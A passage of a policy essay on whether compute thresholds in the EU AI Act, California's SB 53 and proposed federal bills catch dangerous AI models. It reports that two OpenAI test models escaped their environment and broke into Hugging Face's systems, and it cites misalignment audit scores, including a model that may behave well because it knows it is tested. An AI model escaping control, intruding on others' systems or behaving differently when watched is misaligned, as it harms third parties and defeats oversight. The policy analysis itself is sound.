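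She argues in part that small new models often beat large older ones. Falcon 180B, released in Abu Dhabi in 2023, has 180 billion parameters, and within a year Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it with eight billion. Hyperdimensional gives a similar example from Cohere, whose open model beat the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Comparing parameters exaggerates the reduction in compute, though, because developers train newer small models on much more data. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took 7.2 × 10^23, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute with one twenty-second of the parameters.

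Heim and Koessler concede much of this, including that as methods improve, developers will need less compute to reach the same ability. They answer that a filter only has to select models for examination, and that lawmakers can change the cutoff. Defenders of thresholds can add that a company with a better method will also use it in its largest training runs, so the most capable models at any time should still be among those trained with the most compute.

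Some research on training methods supports the defenders. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, which favours whoever has the most compute. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. But those two runs differ in compute by a factor of 100,000, whereas a model trained with just under 10^26 operations and one trained with well over that may differ by a factor of three or four. When the difference is that small, one developer's better methods could easily outweigh another's larger run.

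The reply is also about how models rank against each other, but the laws set a fixed cutoff. Even if the largest models were always the most capable, a cutoff of 10^26 operations would miss dangerous models once 10^25 operations were enough to train one.

### How fast the required compute falls

Epoch AI has measured how quickly that happens. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Performance here means prediction error on standard collections of text. Halving every eight months makes training about 2.8 times cheaper in operations each year, and a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months:

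8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months.

At that rate, a developer could have used about 10^25 operations by January 2026 to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 introduced the US threshold. The plausible range for the rate puts that date between March 2025 and September 2027. The estimate is limited as evidence about danger because it concerns prediction error rather than harmful abilities and does not extend past 2023.

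In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Both larger training runs and better methods lower the loss, so this acceleration alone does not show that OpenAI now needs less compute for the same result.

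Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in models' ability to better algorithms. He considers total training compute a far poorer guide to a model's ability than its pre-training loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures, which are given in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from mid-2024 to early 2025. It was 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, and 0.225 for an unreleased internal model of November 2026.

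### Different abilities from the same loss

Pre-training loss is a loose guide to a model's ability because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The table lists the pre-training loss of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so loss figures are comparable only within each company.

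| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on the index. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, explains that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for o1-high took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, which implies that OpenAI gained about 15 points with at most 10 per cent more operations. A GPT-4o-sized model just under a cutoff could therefore become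 much more capable while staying under it or only just crossing it.

OpenAI put far more into pre-training GPT-4.5 than o3, and GPT-4.5 reached a clearly lower loss, but it scores 12 points lower on the index. Kaplan cites the two models to argue against Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, since such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before o3. A rule based on compute has the same flaw whenever one company uses its operations for pre-training and another uses fewer operations for reinforcement learning.

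The effect is visible across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss sped up more than ability did. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites METR's range of four to ten times for the speed-up in OpenAI's loss, and adds that measures of ability did not speed up to match. It also notes that Anthropic used different test settings for its index scores, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

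The European Commission and the American states both count reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, so operation counts will grow as its share of training grows. But a given ability now requires fewer operations. Lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26 when almost all training compute went into pre-training, and the same figures now correspond to more capable models.

A legal threshold based on loss would not be much better than one based on compute. Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it ends the pre-training run, because customers pay for the finished product. He also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. An operation count is harder to manipulate because the chips must perform the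 operations, although a developer can still shift work into activities that the law does not count.

### Computation after training, and small copies of large models

The computation a model uses while it answers a question is one such activity. Suppose a model completes a hard task in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the user can cheaply check whether an attempt worked. The chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is

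1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

If the model has one trillion active parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, each attempt takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. All 60 attempts take 1.2 × 10^18 operations, about one eighty-millionth of the American cutoff, and none of these operations count towards it. Attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so they are not fully independent. A user who has to run a laboratory experiment to check each answer also cannot practically check 60. Repeated attempts work best for tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answers.

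Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold. A small model trained on a large one's answers needs far fewer operations than the large one did, because it does not have to learn the patterns in raw text from scratch. For example, a developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and use its answers to train another with 8 × 10^24. The large model would exceed every cutoff in force, while the small one would fall below them all unless California decided to count the larger model's training toward the smaller one's total.

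Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly point out that a distilled model rarely surpasses the one it learned from, so a regulator that examined the large model would know roughly the worst that the small one could do. But the large model's safeguards do not pass to the distilled model. A company can monitor the users of a model that runs on its own computers, but not the users of a small model with similar abilities that somebody has published. A rival can also distil a model without its developer's help, by sending it questions through its public service and training on its answers.

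Merging existing models takes even less compute. Hyperdimensional describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI combined open models into one that did better on benchmarks than any of its components, without training a model from scratch. The Commission's rule for merged models adds up the compute behind the components, so it works only if somebody knows which models were merged.

### McCandlish's disclosure

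Companies have kept buying more chips, so the leading models could have stayed above the American cutoff of 10^26 operations despite all these developments. But on 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan's article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many considerably fewer. Kaplan's article makes the same claim, and press reports of it are based on these two statements.

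McCandlish gave no total for any model and no accounting method. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. But a model's legal total can depend on private synthetic data, which the Commission counts, and on the training of any larger model used to produce it. A Claude model just under 10^26 by Anthropic's count might exceed that threshold by another count.

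Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that because the statement says "most", it is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations for its strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, and probably for Opus 5.5. He guesses that several earlier Opus models fall below the cutoff. If he is right, the cutoff still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses others that were among the best in the world when they came out. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 operations, so a well-informed outsider had placed them on the wrong side of the cutoff.

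There are reasons to believe McCandlish. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively. He also used it to argue for a stricter rule, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But a company benefits from a reputation for training more efficiently than its rivals, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. The disclosure also covers only Anthropic, and McCandlish says the company does not know other developers' figures.

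If the statement is accurate, it weakens the defenders' best argument about timing, that new abilities appear first in models above the cutoff, where regulators can see them coming, because at least some models that advanced the frontier were below 10^26. California's law does not require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, however capable the model is. Anthropic may test and describe these models anyway, but it would do so voluntarily, as it did before the law existed. If dangerous models were spread evenly among the Claude models of 2026, the American cutoff would miss more than half of them. Dangerous models are probably concentrated among the strongest, so the cutoff likely misses a smaller share, but nobody can calculate that share without the totals.

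Kaplan expects the problem to grow. He thinks that as AI systems take over more of the research, a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the speed of its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Under the current rules, most compute for experiments does not count toward the threshold, so a company's total compute use could grow enormously while the count for each of its models stays the same.

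### From ability to harm

The last relation in the chain, between ability and harm, is the least regular. Ability limits what a model can do, but harm also depends on who has access to the model, how well its developer contains it and whether it tends to misbehave. Kaplan published some evidence on that tendency from Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through the same later training. The audits scored misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct against the developer's intentions, and a lower score is better.

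| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

In this group the larger models behaved better, so a threshold based on size would select the less misaligned ones. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. A highly capable model that behaves well can still do more damage than a weaker one if people misuse it. The result therefore weakens the case for compute only as a predictor of accidents in which a model acts on its own.

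In one such accident, in July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI made the incident public itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of this triggered a duty under California's law.

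### Why SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face incident

Accounts differ on why the law did not cover the incident. According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish blames reliance on the compute cutoff. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the State of California said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", a phrase that could refer either to compute or to the seriousness of the incident. OpenAI's response points to internal testing as the reason. In August, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents.

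The text of the law best supports the seriousness explanation. A loss of control over a frontier model is reportable only if it injures or kills someone, and deception of the developer is reportable only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic harm also counts, but Constantin mentions no injury and no damage near that scale. An intrusion into another company's computers does not by itself meet the definition.

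This explanation does not depend on the two models' operation counts. McCandlish's explanation requires both counts to have been below 10^26, and he has said that Anthropic cannot know other developers' training figures. Constantin's list of the changes OpenAI requested does not include a lower cutoff, but it does include a new kind of reportable incident, in which a model's conduct could defeat a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI probably would not have proposed this definition if the existing one already covered such conduct.

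Internal testing explains less than OpenAI's request suggests, because SB 53 already covers a company once it starts a large enough training run. The California Legislature's summary of the bill also mentions assessments of internal use that go to the state. The law exempts deception in an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. Timing still matters because the transparency report is due only at release, so the state may have had no published description of the models when they escaped.

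The incident is therefore weak evidence that the compute cutoff missed a dangerous model. If the two models were above 10^26, the filter flagged them, but the law's reporting duty was too narrow. If they were below it, the threshold produced a false negative. In either case, California would have needed to widen its definition of an incident. For models below 10^26, that alone would not have been enough, because the reporting duty applies to frontier models.

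The gap also weakens the law's wider purpose, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. The paper concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outside researchers cannot use them to estimate how many dangerous models the cutoff misses.

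### California's proposals of November 2026

California has since proposed to widen the law. The state's Government Operations Agency released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after what the governor calls dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political philosopher Rob Reich, advised on the report.

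The report's main recommendation on scope is that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, replacing the standards that companies write for themselves. It also recommends wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The governor's summary of these recommendations does not mention a compute cutoff, so it is unclear whether "all" would include a company whose models are far below 10^26 operations, or whether the cutoff would still apply to some duties.

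The proposals address the cause that the statute's text suggests, since wider reporting could cover an intrusion that injures nobody. Standards for every company would also cover a model below the 10^26 threshold. But the proposals are only recommendations, which Newsom has presented as a blueprint for state legislation (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), so SB 53 keeps its present scope until lawmakers act.

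### How far the defenders' replies go

Defenders can answer that compute thresholds were never meant to catch every dangerous model. Heim and Koessler want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute. A specialised model that designs proteins, for example, may take few operations to train and still be dangerous, so a separate rule for biology makes more sense than a lower general cutoff. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had such a rule. The state laws do not cover specialised models, because they apply only to models for general use. Liability and criminal law still cover small models, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm. None of this helps with the models McCandlish described, which are general, near the frontier and the kind that the thresholds were supposed to find.

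Designation deals better with dangerous models below the threshold, but only in Europe. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. It would easily notice a famous chatbot that outperformed models above the line, but the power is much less effective for a model that few people have heard of or that its developer uses only internally. Designation also comes late, since the evidence usually comes from tests or use after release, when copies of an open model may already be in circulation. The lower European cutoff matters more than this power, because any Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26 already meets the presumption of systemic risk in the EU.

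California's law gives regulators no power to designate models below the compute threshold, and the legislature deliberately removed some flexibility from the bill. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, supporters narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They excluded foundation models below the threshold, raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped the attorney general's power to adjust the law by regulation. That power covered the definition of a "large developer" and was meant to keep the law up to date with technology, according to the Assembly's analysis of an earlier version. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes.

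Lawmakers could respond to McCandlish's disclosure most directly by lowering the cutoff. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. That would bring more Claude models under the law, although it is unclear from the disclosure how many are below even 10^25. A lower cutoff would also flag many more harmless models, though applying it only to large developers would partly offset this.

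If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would make up for only about 27 months of progress. It would make up for less if Kaplan is right that algorithms are now improving faster. A lower threshold also doesn't address the compute used to run a model after training, and it covers a distilled model only if that model's own training uses enough compute. McCandlish himself wants regulators to look beyond the size of single training runs, at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

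## Harmless models caught by the threshold, and where to set it

A lower cutoff would catch some of the dangerous models that the law now misses, but it would also flag more harmless ones. Every false positive costs a developer money and takes up the regulator's time. Lawmakers have to weigh that money and time against the harm that missed models could do.

### What a false positive costs

Staff time is probably the largest direct cost. Anthropic (2026) gives a detailed idea of the work in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal rules that it published in June. A covered company would test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and publish a summary of the results. It would also have to

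- publish a safety framework and certify every year that it follows it
- publish a risk report at least every six months
- hire an independent evaluator
- regularly test its own security by attacking it.

A company with a harmless model would do most of the same work as a company with a dangerous one, because it can show that its model is harmless only by testing it.

Reliable public estimates of what such duties cost per model are lacking, but the cost probably varies a great deal between companies. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. These companies mainly have to add some paperwork, while a newcomer has to hire a team to comply.

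The cost of an examination also depends little on the size of the training run, so it burdens smaller projects more. Suppose an examination costs $2 million, an invented figure. At the rental price and chip speed assumed earlier, it would add 1.4 per cent to the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, which is about $144 million, and 14 per cent to the cost of a run of 10^25 operations, which is about $14 million.

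Delaying a harmless model's release can cost its developer more than the examination. The EU and California do not require approval before release, so a company there loses time only if it has to wait for its own tests. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the developer of a harmless model expected $120 million in revenue over the next year, a three-month wait for approval would cost it about $30 million.

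A flagged company also takes on legal risk, since a large developer in California can face a penalty for failing to file a required report even if its model never harms anyone.

Defenders reply that a compute threshold spares most developers all of this. The Institute for Law and AI calls such thresholds an effective way to "right-size" AI policy and recommends combining them with exemptions and graduated requirements. Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting start-ups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. The argument is strong at 10^26 operations, since few small companies can spend $144 million on one training run, but weaker at 10^25, because a start-up with a few wealthy investors can afford $14 million.

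### A rule for choosing the cutoff

Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as

extra dangerous models caught × cost of a miss > extra harmless models flagged × cost of an examination.

The cost of a miss is the average loss to society when nobody examines a dangerous model, minus what the examination would have cost. Dividing both sides gives a form that is easier to use:

cost of a miss / cost of an examination > extra harmless models flagged / extra dangerous models caught.

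In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, the cutoff flagged 30 models and caught 8 of the dangerous ones. Suppose a lower cutoff flags 120 models and catches 9, and an even lower one flags 400 and catches all 10.

| | Highest cutoff | Middle cutoff | Lowest cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 30 | 120 | 400 |
| Dangerous models caught | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Harmless models flagged | 22 | 111 | 390 |
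| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Lowering the threshold from the highest cutoff to the middle one catches one more dangerous model but flags 89 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is more than 89 times as bad as examining a harmless one. Lowering it again to the lowest cutoff catches one more dangerous model and flags another 279 harmless ones, so a miss would have to be more than 279 times as bad.

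Averages can hide how little the extra examinations add. At the middle cutoff, a regulator finds nine dangerous models in 120 examinations, or about one in 13. It would have found eight of them with only 30 examinations, so the other 90 yield just one more.

The next table shows the total loss from false alarms and misses at each cutoff, measured in examinations. If a miss counts as much as 200 examinations, for example, the total for the highest cutoff is 22 + 2 × 200 = 422.

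| Cost of one miss | Highest cutoff | Middle cutoff | Lowest cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examinations | **122** | 161 | 390 |
| 200 examinations | 422 | **311** | 390 |
| 500 examinations | 1,022 | 611 | **390** |

The best cutoff, in bold, gets lower as a miss becomes more harmful. Nobody knows how much harm a miss would do, so lawmakers cannot calculate the best cutoff this way. They can still calculate how harmful a miss would have to be to justify a proposed cutoff, and ask whether that much harm is plausible.

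The rule assumes that someone has time to examine every flagged model. Suppose a regulator can examine only 30 models a year. With the highest cutoff, it examines all 30 flagged models and finds 8 dangerous ones. If it uses the middle cutoff and picks 30 of the 120 flagged models at random, it finds only 2 or 3 on average. If it instead examines the models with the most compute first, it finds the same 8 as before. A lower cutoff therefore helps only if the regulator gets more evaluators or if developers do much of the examination themselves.

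Qualified evaluators may soon be harder to hire. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to engage external safety auditors.

### Why lighter duties justify a lower cutoff

The best cutoff depends on what the law requires, because the requirements determine the cost of an examination. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to an accident that causes $1 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose a full examination costs $2 million and halves the chance of the accident, while a short report to the regulator costs $100,000 and reduces it by a tenth. Catching a dangerous model is then worth $50 million with an examination and $10 million with a report.

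The middle cutoff in the example flags 90 more models than the highest one and catches one more dangerous model:

- 90 examinations cost $180 million and save $50 million
- 90 reports cost $9 million and save $10 million.

The lower cutoff is therefore a bad choice for the examination but marginally worthwhile for the report. The examination is still well worth requiring at the highest cutoff, where 30 examinations cost $60 million and save $400 million.

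This agrees with Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter requirements should come with a higher cutoff, but lighter requirements support a lower cutoff only if their cost falls faster than their usefulness. No cutoff would justify a report so short that it gave the regulator no useful information.

The $1 billion in this example is the property damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but a biological weapon could do far more harm. If the accident cost $10 billion, catching one more dangerous model would be worth $500 million, and even the full examination would be worthwhile at the middle cutoff.

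### How many models the cutoffs cover

Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI estimates that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations by April 2025, and two had used more than 10^26. Their forecast is a reasonable guide to the numbers since then. The table gives its median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

| Cutoff | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
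|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning first estimated how much computation the world would use for AI, which grew about 4.1-fold a year in their median estimate. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get the ranges.

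The true counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the ranges the forecasting method predicted. That is only mildly encouraging, since the method was fitted to data from the same years. The forecast's medians are probably too low, because it relies on a database of notable models that leaves out some that few people use or cite. On the other hand, some of the models counted are available only outside Europe and America, so European and American laws do not cover them.

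The forecast for 10^26 may be too high for a different reason. Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep putting most of their training compute into very large runs, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic often reached the frontier in 2026 with smaller runs.

The totals include old models that few people still use, so the number of new models is a better measure of a regulator's workload. The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, or one every 11 days, and about 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning warn that this growth could strain regulators and burden too many developers. They suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules.

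#### Comparing 10^25 and 10^26

By the median forecast, a cutoff of 10^25 would cover 53 more models at the end of 2026 than a cutoff of 10^26. With the invented costs above, examining all 53 would cost $106 million. The examinations would save $100 million if two of the models were dangerous and $150 million if three were, so they would be worthwhile only if at least three were dangerous. Requiring only a short report on each model would cost $5.3 million, which would be worthwhile if even one were dangerous.

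So the choice between the European and American cutoffs depends mostly on how many dangerous models lie between them. That number was probably close to zero when lawmakers chose the cutoffs in 2023, but McCandlish's disclosure makes it harder to believe that it still is. A lower cutoff would help mainly with companies that would otherwise do little testing, however, and Anthropic says it tests its models whether or not the law requires it.

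### Whether the number is arbitrary

Critics are right that nothing special happens to a model at 10^25 operations. Ability and danger increase gradually, so any cutoff is partly a convention, like a speed limit, but some cutoffs are better than others. Kumar and Manning expect no model to exceed 10^29 operations by the end of 2028, so a cutoff there would catch nothing by then. By the end of 2023, 54 notable models had exceeded 10^23 operations, and only 4 of them had exceeded 10^25. A cutoff of 10^23 would therefore have flagged 50 more models than a cutoff of 10^25, and probably none of them was dangerous.

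Evidence can rule out such extremes, but it cannot show that 1 × 10^25 is better than 1.3 × 10^25. A slightly wrong choice does little harm, since few models fall between the two. A round number is also easier to remember, and if several governments use the same number, companies have only one threshold to check.

The objection applies more strongly to the way the American figure spread. The states kept a number from 2023, when models needed far more operations to reach a given ability. A legislature that keeps such a number for convenience should at least be able to explain why it still separates the models that need examination from those that do not.

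### Reasons to move the line

Better training methods are the main reason to lower a cutoff, because they increase the number of dangerous models that each reduction catches for the same number of false alarms.

Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast in which chip efficiency improves 1.65-fold a year. If the price of an hour on a chip stayed the same, a run of 10^25 operations that cost $14.4 million would cost about $5.3 million two years later. More small companies would then cross the threshold, many of them with models well behind the frontier, and it would flag more harmless models each time the cost fell.

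If evaluators examined 40 models trained with between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations and found all of them harmless, regulators would have good reason to raise the threshold to 3 × 10^25. That evidence would soon go out of date as training methods improved, so regulators would have to keep examining a few recent models below the new threshold to check whether excluding them was still safe.

Training methods and chips improve at the same time, so the cost of training a model with a given ability falls quickly. If the operations needed for that ability halve every eight months, they fall eightfold in two years. If the price per operation also falls 2.7-fold over the same period, the cost of training falls about 22-fold, from $144 million to less than $7 million. Small companies can then train models that only the largest could train two years earlier. If those models are dangerous, no cutoff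 can both catch them and spare small developers.

#### Who can change it

The laws and proposals differ in who may move the line and in which direction.

| Law or proposal | Cutoff | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Up or down |
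| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | 10^26 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Up only |

An older federal bill from 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, set a compute cutoff of 10^26 that officials could redefine only with Congress's approval.

LawAI recommends that lawmakers state a definition's purpose in the law, review the definition periodically, and choose a capable body to update it, with the information and expertise to do so. The European arrangement fits this advice fairly well, because the Commission has the power to change the threshold and receives compute estimates from every company that notifies it. California's department has to make its recommendations without such estimates.

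### A line tied to the frontier

A law could also define the cutoff relative to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning give an example in which a regulator looks up the largest training run so far and, for the next three months, covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run had used 10^27 operations, the cutoff would be 10^26. If a company then trained a model with 4 × 10^27, the next cutoff would be 4 × 10^26.

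Setting the threshold relative to the largest model would make the regulator's workload much steadier. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35 across those years. A factor of about three would capture 6 to 8 new models a year, and a factor of about 30 would capture 20 to 24.

A steady workload is convenient, but it doesn't show that the cutoff is in the right place. If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could help someone make a biological weapon this year, a similar model could do so next year. In the example, the first would be above the cutoff and the second below it, only because another company had trained something larger. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between an absolute and a relative cutoff depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of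 compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The risk of helping an amateur make a weapon seems to depend mostly on the absolute amount. A relative cutoff makes more sense for dangers that nobody has seen before, since these are likely to appear first in the most advanced models.

A relative line would also be harder for companies to plan around. A training run can last longer than three months, so it might start above the cutoff and finish below it, or the reverse if the regulator corrected its figures. The regulator would need to collect developers' operation counts and publish at least the largest. The model trained with the most operations is also no longer reliably the most capable. If one company trained an inefficient model with 10^28 operations, the cutoff would rise to 10^27 and might exempt nearly everyone else.

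*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post about the California bill vetoed in 2024, describes a version that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also smaller models that their developers expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The effective cutoff would have fallen as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, matching that 10^26 model two years later would take about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the present European threshold. The drawback is that developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

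The same post describes an exemption for developers who determined that their model could not cause massive harm. Lawmakers later removed it, which the author thought made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. An exemption like this reduces the burden of false positives, because a company with a harmless model can stop early. But it is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a company that wants the exemption has a reason not to look very hard for dangers.

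### The federal proposals of 2026

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

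The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same cutoff as the states, 10^26 operations, and likewise counts later training. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, explains that the June draft relied only on revenue, so a company with rich investors and no sales could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the bill. Under the July text, crossing the compute threshold is enough to require a company to publish information and report incidents. Larger companies have additional duties, including hiring an independent auditor every year.

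The bill's instructions for updating the cutoff come close to the rule above. The Under Secretary must set it where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not. The decision must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, and the effect on the companies concerned. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must also decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, also describes a power to increase the thresholds.

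The bill does not allow a decrease, so these instructions are partly impossible to follow. The Under Secretary could raise the cutoff in response to cheaper hardware but could not lower it in response to better algorithms. The drafters may have wanted to reassure companies that an agency could not extend its own powers. But if more dangerous models appear below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Congress could avoid this by allowing decreases with safeguards, such as a long notice period. The bill already requires at least 180 days' notice before an increase takes effect.

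The proposals have changed since July. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan has introduced a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, and the other serious bills are the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These duties cost far more per model than publishing a report, so whatever cutoffs the bills adopt, wrongly covering a harmless model would burden its developer more than it does under SB 53.

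#### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's framework and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would both cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these conditions at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

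The framework sets a lower threshold than California's and imposes heavier duties, which seems to contradict the principle that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The company-size condition mostly resolves this, because a false positive does little harm to a large company. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $2 million examination takes 0.4 per cent of that revenue. However, the condition also misses some dangerous models, since a small company that trained one with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the framework.

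#### David Sacks's objection

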